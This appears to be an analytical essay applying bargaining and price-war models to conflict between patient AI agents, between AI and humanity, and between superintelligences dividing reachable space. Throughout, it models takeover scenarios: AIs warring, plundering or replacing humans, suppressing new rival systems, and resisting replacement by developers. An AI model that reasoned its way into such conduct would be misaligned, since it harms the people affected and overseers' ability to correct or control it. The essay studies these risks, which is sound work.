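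The same logic applies to other situations in which each player can end a relationship when it chooses. Wiseman suggests the timing of elections as an example. Parties in a coalition might all do better by governing together for a full term, but the coalition may not last if each party can force an election when its own support peaks.

### Gains from cooperation against sole control

In the example, two agents at peace produced no more than a sole survivor would. Cooperation is often worth more than that, because rivals can trade or specialise. Let sole control be worth 1 unit a year and peace be worth R units a year to both sides together. Let p be a side's chance of victory when it is at its strongest and its rival is at its weakest. With two similar rivals, war is inevitable for very patient agents if

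p > R/2.

The left-hand side is what each rival could get by waiting for its best moment and then fighting. The right-hand side is half the value of peace. If both rivals could get more than half this way, peace cannot give both of them as much.

| Value of peace compared with sole control (R) | Chance of victory above which patient rivals fight |
|---|---|
| 1.0 | 50% |
| 1.2 | 60% |
| 1.5 | 75% |
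| 1.8 | 90% |
| 2.0 | No chance is high enough |

Wiseman illustrates the last row with two shops at opposite ends of a street where customers dislike walking. A shop with no rival earns the most by serving only the nearer half of the street, so two shops that cooperate together earn twice as much as one. Neither shop gains by driving the other out of business, so peace is possible at any level of patience.

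The condition is close to exact. If a side's chance of winning a war it starts is always below R/2, patient rivals can sustain an equal division, though patience does not guarantee that they will.

The value of p depends on how widely the rivals' relative strength swings. Suppose the weaker side is one setback away from elimination, the stronger side is k setbacks away, and each setback is equally likely to hit either side. The stronger side loses only if the next k setbacks all hit it, so its chance of victory is 1 − (1/2)ᵏ. That is 75% when k is 2, 87.5% when k is 3 and 97% when k is 5, and peace is possible only if R is at least 1.5, 1.75 and 1.94 respectively. Peace between rivals whose relative strength varies widely therefore requires cooperation to be worth almost twice as much as sole control.

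Permanent damage from war raises R, because it lowers the value of what a survivor controls. If peace yields 1.2 times as much as undamaged sole control and war destroys 20% of all future output, R becomes 1.2/0.8, or 1.5. Peacetime arms spending lowers R. With no gains from cooperation, arms spending of 2.2% of output and a war that permanently destroys 10% of output, R is 0.978/0.9, or about 1.09. If a side could ever expect a 55% chance of victory, that would then be enough to rule out lasting peace between very patient rivals.

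### When patience is limited

Less patient rivals have another way to keep the peace, which is to give the leader more while it leads. In the example with A and B, the leader compares two amounts:

1. If it waits a year instead of fighting, it can get at most the whole yield of R instead of p, a gain of R − p.
2. If the lead then changes hands, its rival can claim p a year, which leaves the former leader with at most R − p. It has lost 2p − R a year, which is worth (2p − R)/r today.
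3. If the chance of losing the lead each year is q, peace is possible only when R − p is at least q(2p − R)/r, or

r ≥ q(2p − R)/(R − p).

With a 70% chance of victory for the leader, peace requires these discount rates:

| Average time a lead lasts | Lowest r for peace if R = 1 | Lowest r for peace if R = 1.2 | Lowest r for peace if R = 1.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 13% | 4% | Any |
| 100 years | 1.3% | 0.4% | Any |
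| 1,000 years | 0.13% | 0.04% | Any |
| 10,000 years | 0.013% | 0.004% | Any |

Agents with a discount rate of 5% could remain at peace even if the lead changed hands every century. With a rate of 0.01% and no gains from cooperation, they could do so only if each lead lasted more than 13,000 years on average. A modest gain from cooperation reduces this minimum to 4,000 years, and a gain of 40% removes it.

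In this example patience only makes peace harder, because the agents divide the yield by agreement and neither can grab extra for itself during peacetime. Firms can also undercut each other's prices for a quick profit, and patience makes that less tempting. Wiseman gives numerical examples in which each effect wins. A firm considers undercutting its rivals at the moment when it is strong and they are weak, knowing that a price war will follow:

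| Number of firms | δ | Share of the monopoly profit from undercutting and fighting | Equal share from cooperating | Can equal sharing last? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.80 | 25.6% | 25% | No |
| 4 | 0.82 | 24.7% | 25% | Yes |
| 3 | 0.90 | 33.28% | 33.33% | Yes |
| 3 | 0.95 | 39.5% | 33.33% | No |

The two examples use slightly different odds of decline and bankruptcy, so the rows for three and four firms do not form a single series. Wiseman adds that a growing market has much the same effect as greater patience. It makes a price war today cheap compared with future monopoly profits, but also makes a single period of undercutting less worthwhile.

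*Oligopolistic equilibrium and financial constraints* presents a related model in which a more efficient firm faces a less efficient one. The probability of a predatory attack again rises with δ. But the danger of bankruptcy can also increase the total profit the firms can sustain by cooperating, with most of it going to the more efficient firm.

An unequal split of profit can preserve peace when an equal split would not. In another of Wiseman's examples, δ is 0.95 and a strong firm could get 51% of the long-run profit by fighting a weak rival, so it refuses an equal split. If the stronger firm instead takes 90% of the profit for as long as it is stronger, its position is worth 64% of the long-run profit, compared with 58% if it undercuts its rival and fights. The larger share directly increases the stronger firm's profit and also makes its lead last longer, because a strong firm earning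 that much has a 5% chance of weakening in each period instead of 17%.

Rivals may also cooperate only when they are evenly matched. Wiseman describes an equilibrium in which two firms keep prices high while their strengths are equal and fight whenever one pulls ahead. Each price war lasts about nine periods and ends in a bankruptcy 56% of the time. Otherwise, the stronger firm weakens and cooperation resumes. If the firms start out equally weak, the first bankruptcy comes after 106 periods on average, compared with fewer than nine if they fought from the beginning.

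### From two firms to many states

Krainin and Wiseman (2016), in *War and Stability in Dynamic International Systems*, apply the argument to international politics. They model any number of fully informed countries that bargain with one another while their military strength varies randomly, depending partly on how much each country consumes. If the countries are patient enough, war is inevitable and quickly spreads through the whole network.

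This result requires strength to change over time. In Krainin's *Multilateral War Bargaining*, three fully informed players bargain only once and always avoid war. The threat of war still influences who allies with whom, but no one has a future decline to fear.

Krainin and Wiseman find that, for countries with limited patience, peace is favoured by equal military strength or by a mechanism that preserves existing inequality. Both reduce the leader's reason to attack now, because a country level with its rivals has no temporary advantage to exploit, and one with a secure lead does not have to fight to keep it. The firms in Wiseman's examples behave the same way when they cooperate only at equal strength, or when a 90% share helps the leader stay ahead.

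The number of countries has no consistent effect. With more rivals, each gets a smaller share of the benefits of peace, which makes war more attractive, but each also has a smaller chance of being the last survivor. In an example from Wiseman's price-war model with a δ of 0.9, equal sharing barely survives with three firms but fails with two or four. A world of many AI agents is therefore not clearly safer or more dangerous than a world of two.

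### Why new entrants can help

The theorem assumes that no new rivals appear. In most economic models, new competitors make it harder for existing firms to cooperate, because they compete away the profits. Wiseman finds that new competitors can make cooperation easier when firms are able to eliminate each other.

A firm that has defeated all its rivals must face the next one alone. A newcomer may think its chances in a price war against a single firm justify the cost of entering. Even if the incumbent wins, another newcomer will eventually follow, so sole control does not last. A group of firms is better protected because they can jointly threaten a price war against anyone who enters, and a newcomer is unlikely to outlast them all.

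Suppose a newcomer that won such a war could expect 20 years of sole control before losing to someone else, and entering costs as much as four years of sole control are worth. Without discounting, entry is worthwhile only if the chance of winning is above 20%. The newcomer therefore enters against one equally strong incumbent, where its chance is 50%, but not against five, where its chance is about 17%. The five incumbents can then share the market indefinitely. None of them wants to start a war, because the others would fight back and newcomers would soon challenge a winner.

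Wiseman proves only that such an equilibrium exists when there are enough incumbents and they are patient enough. Other equilibria also exist, some with lower prices. British shipping cartels around 1900 offer some historical support, since they jointly cut their prices when a new company entered, especially one with little money. In an interview with Quartz, a researcher who had modelled competition between Uber and Lyft described a similar incentive. If Uber feared that a stronger company might replace Lyft, it would compete less fiercely when Lyft was in trouble, to help Lyft survive. Without that fear, Uber might respond to Lyft's weakness with a price war.

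This kind of peace is good for the incumbents and bad for almost everyone else. Customers pay monopoly prices from the start, and newcomers face a united attack. Established AI agents might likewise keep the peace among themselves by suppressing any new system that could become a rival.

### Which conditions AI agents would meet

Backups could make elimination impossible, and the theorem would then not apply. Wiseman mentions a parallel, an American railroad cartel of the 1880s. When a railroad went bankrupt, the courts relieved it of most of its fixed costs and told it to cut prices to win more business, so driving a competitor into bankruptcy did not eliminate it. When rivals can't be eliminated, the usual results for repeated games hold, and patience helps to sustain cooperation.

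A backup protects an agent in this way only if it can restore the agent's power. A stored copy with no hardware to run on cannot bargain or retaliate, so a rival that seized all the data centres would have effectively eliminated the agent. Backups that only delay defeat deter moderately patient agents but may not deter extremely patient ones. Suppose that destroying every backup took 1,000 years of fighting, during which neither side received anything. At a discount rate of 0.01%, a 70% chance of sole control after that war would still be worth 0.63 units a year, compared with 0.5 for an equal share of a prize that yields 1 unit a year. At a rate of 1%, a war of only 50 years would reduce the value to 0.43, so equal sharing would be better.

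Elimination must also be avoidable in peacetime, which depends on who controls the agents. If developers routinely replace their systems, an agent can lose everything without being attacked by a rival, and this risk also makes sole control worth less to it. An agent that could prevent its own replacement would be closer to the firms in the theorem.

Copying has several effects that favour war. If a lagging agent can copy the leader's methods, leads will tend to shrink, and a leader that expects to lose its advantage has a reason to attack at its peak. Wiseman's proof assumes an upper limit on strength, but he suspects that the result also holds without one if strength tends to return towards an average, which copying could cause. Copying might also reduce the gains from cooperation. A country that destroys a trading partner loses the skills of that partner's workers, while an AI agent that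 captured a rival's hardware could run more copies of itself and might learn to do whatever the rival had done. R could then be close to 1, and even a slight advantage would be enough for war.

Cooperation might still bring large gains if the agents' abilities depended on knowledge that a victor could not capture, or if their goals differed so much that they wanted different resources. The second case is like that of the two shops, which each mainly value their own half of the street.

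A lasting lead can protect peace, but only if its size stays fixed. Patient rivals could then settle on terms that reflected the stronger agent's power, since that agent would have no reason to wait for a better moment or fear a decline. A permanent advantage on average does not have this effect if the size of the lead varies. Wiseman shows that even a firm with lower costs than its rivals would want to start a price war when its advantage was largest. If the lead only grows, the weaker side has the incentive to attack, as in the models of steady shifts in power.

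Wiseman suspects that agents could not avoid the problem by hiding how strong they are. An agent at the top of its range would still know that its rivals were probably weaker, and would still expect its own position to get worse.

The ability to make binding promises would help far more. If firms could commit to future prices, weak firms could credibly promise a strong one a high share forever, and the strong firm would not need a price war. The division would still depend on who was ahead when they made the agreement. Two AI agents that expected to gain this ability soon might therefore compete hardest just before they signed, because a temporary lead then would fix their shares permanently.

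## A patient agent facing a weaker or less patient one

The analysis so far assumes that rivals discount the future at the same rate. That is unlikely when a long-lived AI agent faces a human government, or another AI system whose developers may soon replace it. A gap in patience can cause a war even if both sides know the odds of winning and neither is growing stronger. A gap in strength raises a different worry, because a strong enough agent might take whatever the weaker side has. Its choice depends partly on how long it expects to benefit from leaving the weaker side alone.

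### Fighting to postpone a defeat

The Tamil Tigers began fighting for a separate state in Sri Lanka in 1983 and lost after a quarter of a century, but for more than two decades they governed their own territory, with courts and a bank. *Stall Wars* (Spaniel, Bils and Judd 2020) examines when the benefit of holding something during a war is enough reason for a side to fight.

In their model, a war lasts T years. During the war, side A holds a share q of the prize and side B holds the rest, while fighting reduces A's yearly payoff by c_A and B's by c_B. At the end, A wins the whole prize with probability p. The two sides can instead agree on a permanent, fixed division. Let a be the weight that A gives to a payoff T years away (A's discount factor raised to the power T), and let b be the same weight for B.

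1. War is worth an average of (1 − a)(q − c_A) + ap a year to A, so A rejects any smaller share.
2. War is worth (1 − b)(1 − q − c_B) + b(1 − p) a year to B, so B rejects any smaller share.
3. If these two minimum shares add up to more than 1, no division satisfies both sides. That happens when

(a − b)(p − q) > (1 − a)c_A + (1 − b)c_B.

If A is the more patient agent, the left-hand side is positive only when p is greater than q. War can therefore occur only if the more patient agent is powerful but holds little during the fighting.

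Suppose agent A discounts the future at 0.01% a year and agent B at 5%. A has an 80% chance of winning a war but would hold only 20% of the prize during it, and each side would lose the equivalent of 5% of the prize for each year of fighting.

| Length of the war | Smallest share A accepts | Smallest share B accepts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 80.0% | 22.6% | 102.6% |
| 20 years | 79.9% | 54.3% | 134.1% |
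| 100 years | 79.4% | 74.6% | 153.9% |
| 1,000 years | 73.8% | 75.0% | 148.8% |
| 20,000 years | 23.8% | 75.0% | 98.8% |

In a 20-year war, A insists on nearly 80% of the prize because it hardly minds waiting for a probable victory. B insists on 54% because it would hold most of the prize for those two decades and cares much less about what comes later. B would demand 46.7% even if it were certain to lose. If both sides discounted at 5%, their minimum shares would be 39.5% and 54.3%, which leaves room for a deal. If both discounted at 0.01%, a deal would still be possible, but the range of acceptable splits would be only 0.02 percentage points wide.

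Different discount rates would normally help two sides to trade, since one wants its share early and the other can wait. Here, B could keep 80% for 20 years and then hand over enough to leave A with 80%. Both would prefer that to war because it avoids the costs of fighting. But after 20 years, B would face the same choice again and would do better by fighting than by handing anything over. A foresees this and rejects the deal. Spaniel and colleagues also prove that war can remain unavoidable when the two sides renegotiate every year and each deal determines what they would hold if fighting broke out.

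War is most likely when it would last an intermediate length of time. B has nothing to gain by stalling if the war would end at once, and A would never collect its winnings if the war never ended. But the intermediate range is huge when one side is very patient. In the example, a deal becomes possible only if the war would last more than about 18,700 years. If A discounted at 1%, that threshold would fall to about 190 years.

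Spaniel and colleagues see the same pattern in Vietnam. Fighting could prolong South Vietnam's existence, which served President Johnson's short-term political aims, while North Vietnam was prepared to wait. The American general Omar Bradley remarked that a hundred years meant nothing to the Viet Cong. Such remarks are weak evidence of anyone's discount rate, so the case illustrates the model but doesn't test it. A patient AI agent that became powerful before it acquired much property would fit the model's conditions better than most states do.

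### Fighting for the freedom to invest

A stronger side can also provoke a war by holding a weaker one back. In *An Economic Theory of War* (Monteiro and Debs, 2018), a hegemon influences the terms on which a weaker challenger gets what it needs to grow, such as oil, credit or access to markets. The hegemon cannot commit to not exploiting this position.

1. The challenger pays for an investment before the two sides bargain over what it produces.
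2. The hegemon offers only as much as the challenger could expect from fighting. A challenger with a 36% chance of victory therefore keeps only 36% of any extra output.
3. Knowing this, it invests too little. It stops when another unit of investment would add less than 1/0.36, or about 2.8, units of output.
4. After a war, the winner keeps everything it produces, so it invests the full amount.

Suppose that investing I units a year produces three times the cube root of I. A producer that kept all its output would invest 1 unit and produce 3, for a profit of 2. The challenger invests only 0.216 units and produces 1.8, for a joint profit of 1.584, so peace wastes 0.416 units a year. If the challenger had a 64% chance of victory, it would invest more and peace would waste only 0.112 units a year. A weak challenger therefore has more to gain from ending the arrangement.

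The discount factor, δ, matters because the waste that a war prevents would begin next year. In the version of the model with no final period, war can become self-fulfilling when δ multiplied by the yearly waste exceeds the combined yearly cost of war. If that cost is 0.3 units, the 36% challenger and the hegemon fight when δ is above 0.72, which means a discount rate below about 39%. If the cost exceeds the yearly waste of 0.416 units, they have no such reason to fight, however patient they are.

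Greater patience changes little here because Monteiro and Debs assume that the costs of war recur every year, as the waste does. If war instead caused a single loss, it would be worth fighting whenever that loss was below 0.416/r. That limit equals about four years of the full profit at a discount rate of 5%, and about 2,080 years at 0.01%.

Patience can also help the two sides avoid the problem. Monteiro and Debs find that very patient states can sustain full investment and peace, but only if the hegemon cannot weaken the challenger much by squeezing it once. In the example, the limit is a 15-percentage-point drop in the challenger's chance of victory. If a single squeeze could lower it further, the hegemon would gain too much power by breaking its word.

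Here, a rising challenger may attack before it has risen, whereas in most models of shifting power the rising side wants to wait and the declining side attacks. If the challenger's chance of victory were about to reach 36% and stay there, peace would still waste more than war, so it would gain nothing by waiting. If it expected to reach 64%, peace would become the better option.

Monteiro and Debs apply this to the Second World War. Japan's economy grew from 15% of the size of America's in 1929 to 23% in 1940, but Japan depended on American oil. It attacked Pearl Harbor less than five months after the United States stopped selling it any. However, the United States was responding to Japanese conquests, not only restraining a competitor's growth. Germany, which declared war on the United States four days after Pearl Harbor, fits the theory less well. It had relied on American loans in the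 1920s, but these dried up because of tighter credit and the crash of 1929, not because Washington set out to hold Germany back.

An AI agent would be in the challenger's position if its operators, or an older AI system, controlled its chips and electricity. The theory suggests that international rules that deterred singling out one party for restrictions would reduce the danger. An independent supply of resources would also help, though it would make the agent harder to control.

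### The ruler who expects to stay

Now suppose one side is so strong that the other cannot resist. In the 1920s, warlords controlled much of China and taxed its people heavily. One of them, Feng Yu-hsiang, was known for suppressing other bandits, and most people in his territory apparently preferred him to the bandits who came and went. In *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development*, Olson (1993) explains why. A roving bandit takes everything, because whatever it leaves will go to someone else. A stationary bandit, who monopolises theft in one area, earns more by taking a regular share and leaving people a reason to produce. He will also pay for public order if it raises his revenue. Olson calls this stake in the territory an "encompassing interest".

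The incentive depends on the ruler's time horizon. A ruler who cares only about the next year gains by seizing any asset worth more than the tax it will yield that year. If a factory is worth 100 units and yields 4 units of tax a year indefinitely, a ruler prefers to leave it alone only if the ruler's discount rate is below 4%. Olson suggests that this is why subjects could sincerely wish their king a long life.

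Thompson (2026), in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, applies the idea to a superintelligence that wants resources and gives no weight to human welfare. It can seize everything now, gaining S, and then take the smaller amount s each year from people who have little reason to produce. Or it can take a tax of T every year. It prefers to tax when

δ(S − s) ≥ S − T.

If people produce 100 units a year, the superintelligence could plunder all 100 this year and take only 10 a year afterward, or it could tax 50 every year. It taxes when its discount factor δ is at least 50/90, or about 0.56. Any discount rate below 80% a year meets that condition, so the AI does not have to be especially patient. Thompson expects it to be patient anyway, because backups would free it from a natural lifespan.

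The ruler's security matters as much as its patience. An AI with an even chance of losing control each year would have a δ of at most 0.5, so in this example it would plunder. A human threat to shut it down could therefore make it treat people worse if the threat was strong enough to shorten its horizon but too weak to deter it. Thompson also warns that making an AI short-sighted as a safety measure could backfire.

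Thompson describes two other restraints. If several superintelligences control different areas and people can move between them, plunder drives people away. The same inequality then applies, where s is now what the AI can take from those who stay. And if a superintelligence has only one chance to take anything, people can refuse to produce more than they need unless it pays them in advance. The AI pays if it is patient enough to wait for the goods and values them more than whatever else it could do with its time. In Thompson's account, the worst outcome happens only if people cannot punish the AI, they cannot leave, and the AI is short-sighted.

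These restraints protect human output more than human welfare. Olson's ruler sets taxes to maximize revenue. Thompson accepts that a superintelligence might enslave people, but argues that it would still feed, educate and care for them where that increased what it could extract. Olson also knew of no long line of absolute rulers who had consistently respected their subjects' property. He blamed this partly on uncertain successions, which an AI that never died might avoid. But he also pointed out that no one can enforce an absolute ruler's promises, which would be just as true if the ruler were an AI.

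### Growth that threatens the ruler

A patient ruler may have a reason to keep its subjects poor. Robinson's *When is a State Predatory?* (2001) models a ruling group that can invest in public goods such as roads. Roads raise output, but they also make it easier for opponents to organise and seize power. When power is valuable enough for the opposition to want it, the rulers invest less than is efficient.

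The more weight rulers give the future, the more they fear losing power. Suppose power has a 1% chance of changing hands each year, whoever holds it. Holding power is then worth 15 times its yearly advantage at a discount rate of 5%, and 50 times at 0.01%. More patient rulers therefore give up more output to avoid even a small increase in the risk. Robinson argues that real predatory regimes do not fit the theory that rulers promote development when they have a long horizon or a stake in the whole economy.

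So Thompson's condition may explain why a patient superintelligence would let people keep working, but it does not show that the superintelligence would let them prosper. It might block whatever could help people challenge it, including education, computing power and new AI systems. People in that position would have the same grievance as the challenger in Monteiro and Debs's model, but a much smaller chance of winning a war.

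Robinson also finds that rulers with plentiful natural resources invest less in their subjects, because the resources make power more valuable without making investment more productive. Factories that needed no human workers could have the same effect.

### When people no longer add to growth

Thompson's argument assumes that taxing people brings in more each year than the AI could get after plundering them. If plunder left it with a larger yearly income than taxation (s above T), his condition would fail at every discount factor, because taxing would bring in less both now and later.

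Thompson uses comparative advantage to explain why a superintelligence would still want human labour. Even if it were better than people at every task, its computing power might be worth more in advanced engineering than in mining zinc, so it would leave the mining to them. But people also use land, energy and materials, and comparative advantage does not guarantee that their output is worth more than what machines could make with the same resources.

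Suppose that people pay the AI 50 units a year in tax, and that machines using the same resources would bring it 60. Replacing people then gains it 10 units a year, which is worth 10/r today:

| Yearly rate r | Largest one-time cost worth paying to replace people | Equivalent in years of tax |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 200 units | 4 |
| 1% | 1,000 units | 20 |
| 0.01% | 100,000 units | 2,000 |

If the machines would bring in only 40 units, the AI would keep people at any discount rate. Patience thus protects people only while they are worth more than their replacements. Once they are worth less, an impatient AI might put off an expensive conversion to machines that a patient one would begin at once. Uncertainty about whether it will need people gives the AI some reason to keep them, since it could replace them later but might be unable to bring them back.

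Olson's own examples support this. He notes that hunter-gatherer bands had little reason to keep slaves because captives produced too little beyond what they needed to live to make guarding them worthwhile. He also compares a stationary ruler to a rancher who protects and waters his cattle. A rancher does that only while cattle are the best use of the land.

Thompson considers a self-sufficient superintelligence that needs nothing from people. He argues that it would have little reason to steal from them but might harm them as a side effect, for example through pollution. People could pay it to stop if both sides could define and enforce the terms cheaply. He adds that greater harm would give people more reason to pay. But it would not give them anything the AI wanted, and an AI with no use for their work might still want their land.

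### War between AI and humanity

In *Will AI and humanity go to war?*, Goldstein (2025) considers AI systems that are roughly as powerful as humanity and have conflicting goals. He leaves out vastly stronger systems because they would lose almost nothing in a war and would have no need to bargain. His argument therefore covers a stage before Thompson's all-powerful AI. He applies Fearon's bargaining model and concludes that three causes of war are especially likely.

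The first cause is disagreement about who would win. Test scores can't be converted into a chance of victory, there has been no earlier war between humans and AI to learn from, and human leaders may refuse to believe that an AI could be a serious opponent. The second is shifting power. AI systems improve with more data and computing power, sometimes suddenly, and may also learn to improve themselves. The third is that there are few obvious limits on fighting. Human armies have often spared each other's cities or civilians because each side had its own to protect. An AI might have neither, which would make it hard for people to retaliate in kind.

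Goldstein considers how fast AI systems make decisions and gain power, but not discount rates or how much either side cares about the distant future. In Fearon's model of a single power shift, only the declining side's discount factor matters, and here that side is humanity. In the earlier example with even odds, a rise of 2.5 percentage points in the rival's chance of victory was enough for war at a discount rate of 5%. At the average adult's rate of 33%, it would take a rise of about 18 points. Human impatience would make a preventive attack less likely, though probably not enough to avert one if AI systems were improving quickly.

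In Fearon's model, the motive for preventive war depends on the size of the rival's rise, and a patient leader may attack a rival that would never catch up. This qualifies the political scientist Jack Levy's view, cited by Goldstein, that the motive is much weaker if the rising side is unlikely to overtake the leader. Krainin showed that when power shifts through growth, even a slow rise can lead patient rivals to war. Goldstein suggests that rivals can bargain their way through gradual shifts but not sudden ones, but he cites Fearon's 1996 paper, which concerns power that shifts because of concessions.

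The 1996 result does apply to another of Goldstein's examples, a dispute over whether AI systems may improve themselves. He sees no obvious compromise, because any permission to improve would shift power. But a series of limited permissions might work if each shifted power only slightly, though not if one could produce a sudden jump in ability.

Goldstein's main remedy for shifting power is to limit how fast AI capabilities grow. That would reassure people, but it would give the AI, like Monteiro and Debs's challenger, a reason to fight for the freedom to invest. The more patient the AI was, the more it would lose from a permanent limit. It would lose little from a temporary one, as long as it believed people would lift the limit on time.

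Goldstein also proposes giving AI systems their own territory, perhaps in Antarctica, and rights to own property and make contracts. A border would give both sides an obvious place to stop fighting, and trade would make peace more valuable. In the model of Spaniel and colleagues, property could also help by letting a patient, powerful agent hold more from the start. But in the 20-year war example, A would have to hold about 75% of the prize during the fighting for any deal to be possible. Holding that much would probably also raise A's chance of winning, which would increase the share it demanded.

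## Two superintelligences dividing the resources of reachable space

Suppose two AI systems, A and B, each control half of the advanced computing hardware on Earth, and no human government can stop either of them. Each has an even chance of winning a war between them. Both want as much matter and energy as they can get, but for conflicting purposes. Nearly all of what they could get lies far beyond the solar system, and neither minds waiting. This is the extreme case of patience, in which the difference between a temporary and a permanent loss is greatest.

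### How much there is to divide

Space is expanding, so light that leaves Earth today will never catch up with the most distant galaxies. *The Edges of Our Universe* (Ord, 2021) puts the farthest distance anyone leaving Earth could reach at 16.5 billion light years and estimates that about 20 billion galaxies lie within that limit. Galaxies at the limit have a redshift of 1.8, meaning expansion stretches their light to 2.8 times its original wavelength. The *Encyclopedia of Astrophysics* (2025) gives the same figure.

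The limit of reachable space is about 16.5 billion light years away and moves inward by about one light year every year. A sphere's volume shrinks proportionally three times as fast as its radius, so the region loses about 3 parts in 16.5 billion each year, or about three galaxies. Ord rounds this fraction to one part in 5 billion, the figure he also gives in *The precipice* (2020). A delay of 50 million years would put 1% of the region out of reach, and a delay of a billion years about 20%. After about 150 billion years, only the 55 galaxies of our Local Group would remain reachable.

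All of this assumes that the expansion of space will keep accelerating. Ord accepts that some evidence casts doubt on the standard model behind that assumption. If the acceleration faded, an agent that waited would probably lose even less.

An agent has to be extraordinarily patient to care about most of these galaxies. A discount rate of 0.01% a year, which looks tiny beside human rates, is far too high:

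| Yearly discount rate | Value lost by waiting a century | Weight on a payoff 100,000 years away | Weight on a payoff 30 billion years away |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 1% | 0.005% | Practically zero |
| One in a million | 0.01% | 90% | Practically zero |
| One in a trillion | One part in 10 billion | Almost 100% | 97% |

The second column counts only discounting, not the shrinking of the reachable region. Even at the speed of light, reaching half of the available galaxies would take 30 billion years. An agent that discounts at 0.01% would hardly care about anything outside the Milky Way, so A and B must have discount rates of around one in a trillion or less. Their yearly risk of ending must be equally small. Ord points out that a civilisation spread over many galaxies could survive the loss of any one settlement, though such a low risk sounds impossible for a machine on one planet. He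 is less confident that the civilisation's values would stay the same for so long.

### What a war would cost

Suppose the war lasts a century and the winner can then rebuild everything and start settling space. In that time the reachable universe shrinks by 2 parts in 100 million. The winner loses access to about 300 galaxies, which is a huge loss by human standards but almost nothing to A or B.

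If the war instead permanently destroyed 1% of what the winner could have had, the winner would lose 200 million galaxies, half a million times the loss from the century's delay.

In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) drew the same contrast for human civilisation. He estimated that every second we delay settling our local supercluster of galaxies could mean the loss of 10²⁹ potential lives, most of them simulated on computers. Yet he concluded that reducing the risk of permanent failure by one percentage point would justify a delay of more than 10 million years. At Ord's rate of loss, the same reduction would justify a delay of about 50 million years.

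A war on Earth seems very unlikely to directly destroy 1% of 20 billion galaxies, since even losing the whole solar system would make no noticeable difference to the total. The most likely cause of permanent loss is that neither side survives to settle space. To an agent that maximises expected resources, a 1% chance of mutual destruction is as bad as the certain loss of 1% of the resources. The war might also damage the winner's goals, or spread into space, where each side might burn up stars to keep them from the other.

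If the winner of a war could eventually rebuild or rediscover what was lost, the loss amounts to a delay. Suppose A and B could make their ships 1% faster by pooling their knowledge. Both would gain about 3%, because the volume that ships can reach grows with the cube of their speed. This gain is a much weaker reason for peace if the winner could work out the faster design alone within a million years. By waiting until then to launch, it would lose only 0.02% of the total. Very patient agents could therefore regard a war as a minor loss even if it devastated everything on Earth, including the people.

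### The deals both sides would accept

When war would waste little, there is still a range of deals that both sides prefer to fighting, but it is narrow. If A and B value every additional galaxy equally, and war would only delay settlement by a century, each will accept any share above 49.999999%. But if each side overestimates its own chance of victory by one part in 50 million, no deal will satisfy both.

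The range is far wider if each additional galaxy is worth less to them than the last. Suppose the value of a share is its square root, so that all the galaxies are worth 1 and a quarter of them are worth 0.5. A guaranteed half is worth √0.5, or about 0.71, while a 50% chance of everything is worth only 0.5. Each side would therefore accept any share above 25%, even if war wasted no resources.

| Value of a share | Damage from war | Range for A's share |
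|---|---|---|
| Proportional to its size | A century's delay | 49.999999% to 50.000001% |
| Proportional to its size | 1% permanently destroyed | 49.5% to 50.5% |
| Its square root | A century's delay | 25% to 75% |
| Its square root | 1% permanently destroyed | 24.75% to 75.25% |

Diminishing returns can also prevent war when the two sides overestimate their chances of winning. If the value each side places on resources is proportional to the square root of the amount it holds, both could believe they had a 70% chance of winning and still prefer an equal split to war.

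Other preferences make war more likely. *When would AGIs engage in conflict?* (Clifton, 2022) warns about agents that enjoy risk or want their rivals to lose. (An AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is a system that can do most of what people can.) If each side valued a share of the resources at the square of its size, each would demand at least 71%, and no fixed division could satisfy both. They could still hold a lottery for everything, which would offer the same gamble without the destruction, provided that the loser honoured the result. A lottery would not help with spite. If war destroyed 1% of the resources, the range of divisions that both sides preferred to war would be one percentage point wide without spite. It would shrink to a third of a point if each side valued a galaxy lost by its rival half as much as one it gained itself, and would vanish if each side valued the two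 equally.

Nobody knows which kind of values a superintelligence would have. Bostrom noted that extra wealth adds little to a rich person's well-being today, but saw no reason why advanced technology could not keep turning resources into longer lives and greater mental powers. *Convergence and Compromise*, an essay from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, suggests that enormous wealth would shift people's attention to the preferences that are hardest to satisfy. Similarly, an AI system with several goals might value each further galaxy equally once it had satisfied the easy ones.

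Even so, the easy goals would still matter in deciding whether to fight, because the loser would fail at those too. Suppose one galaxy is enough to satisfy goals that make up 10% of the value each agent places on having everything, and the other 90% grows in proportion to the agent's share. An even chance of getting everything or nothing is then worth half as much as having everything, and so is a guaranteed 44.4% share. Both agents would therefore prefer any split between 44.4% and 55.6% to war, even if war did no damage. A fairly small satiable part of an agent's values could discourage war more than the threat of losing 200 million galaxies.

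The two sides might also want different things. In one of Forethought's examples, a group that wants a comfortable human utopia takes the Milky Way and a group that wants to maximise total welfare takes every other galaxy, which gives both nearly everything they want. Forethought expects few such bargains between agents that value every galaxy equally and do not discount, because each would want to use the same matter in its own very specific way.

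Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal for whether we get a good future* describes an exception, which is something that everyone values no matter who provides it. Suppose a galaxy devoted to A's own purposes is worth 1 to A and nothing to B, and the reverse for B, but a galaxy devoted to a shared purpose is worth 0.6 to each. If they split the galaxies evenly and each uses its half for its own purposes, each gets an average of 0.5 per galaxy. If they devote every galaxy to the shared purpose, each gets 0.6, while a war is still worth at most 0.5. But each would then be tempted to divert its half to its own purposes, so they would need a way to enforce the agreement.

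### When one side starts to pull ahead

Suppose A's strength is about to grow. At a discount rate of one in a trillion, the speed limit on power shifts is so low that almost any lasting rise would exceed it. Whether B attacks then depends on how much of the gains from peace B can still claim after A has grown.

With values proportional to size and 1% permanent destruction, B will tolerate a rise of only half a percentage point, even if it can count on half the gains. Square-root values make B much more tolerant:

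1. Fighting now, at even odds, is worth 0.5 to B.
2. Once A's chance of victory has risen to p, A would accept any share above p², and B any share above (1 − p)².
3. If they settle in the middle of that range, A gets p and B gets 1 − p.
4. B's share is then worth √(1 − p), which is at least 0.5 as long as p is no more than 75%.

B could therefore tolerate a rise of 25 percentage points. But if A could force B to accept the bottom of the range, B's share would be worth only 1 − p, and B would attack if it expected any rise. Diminishing returns create large gains from peace, but the stronger side may still take them all.

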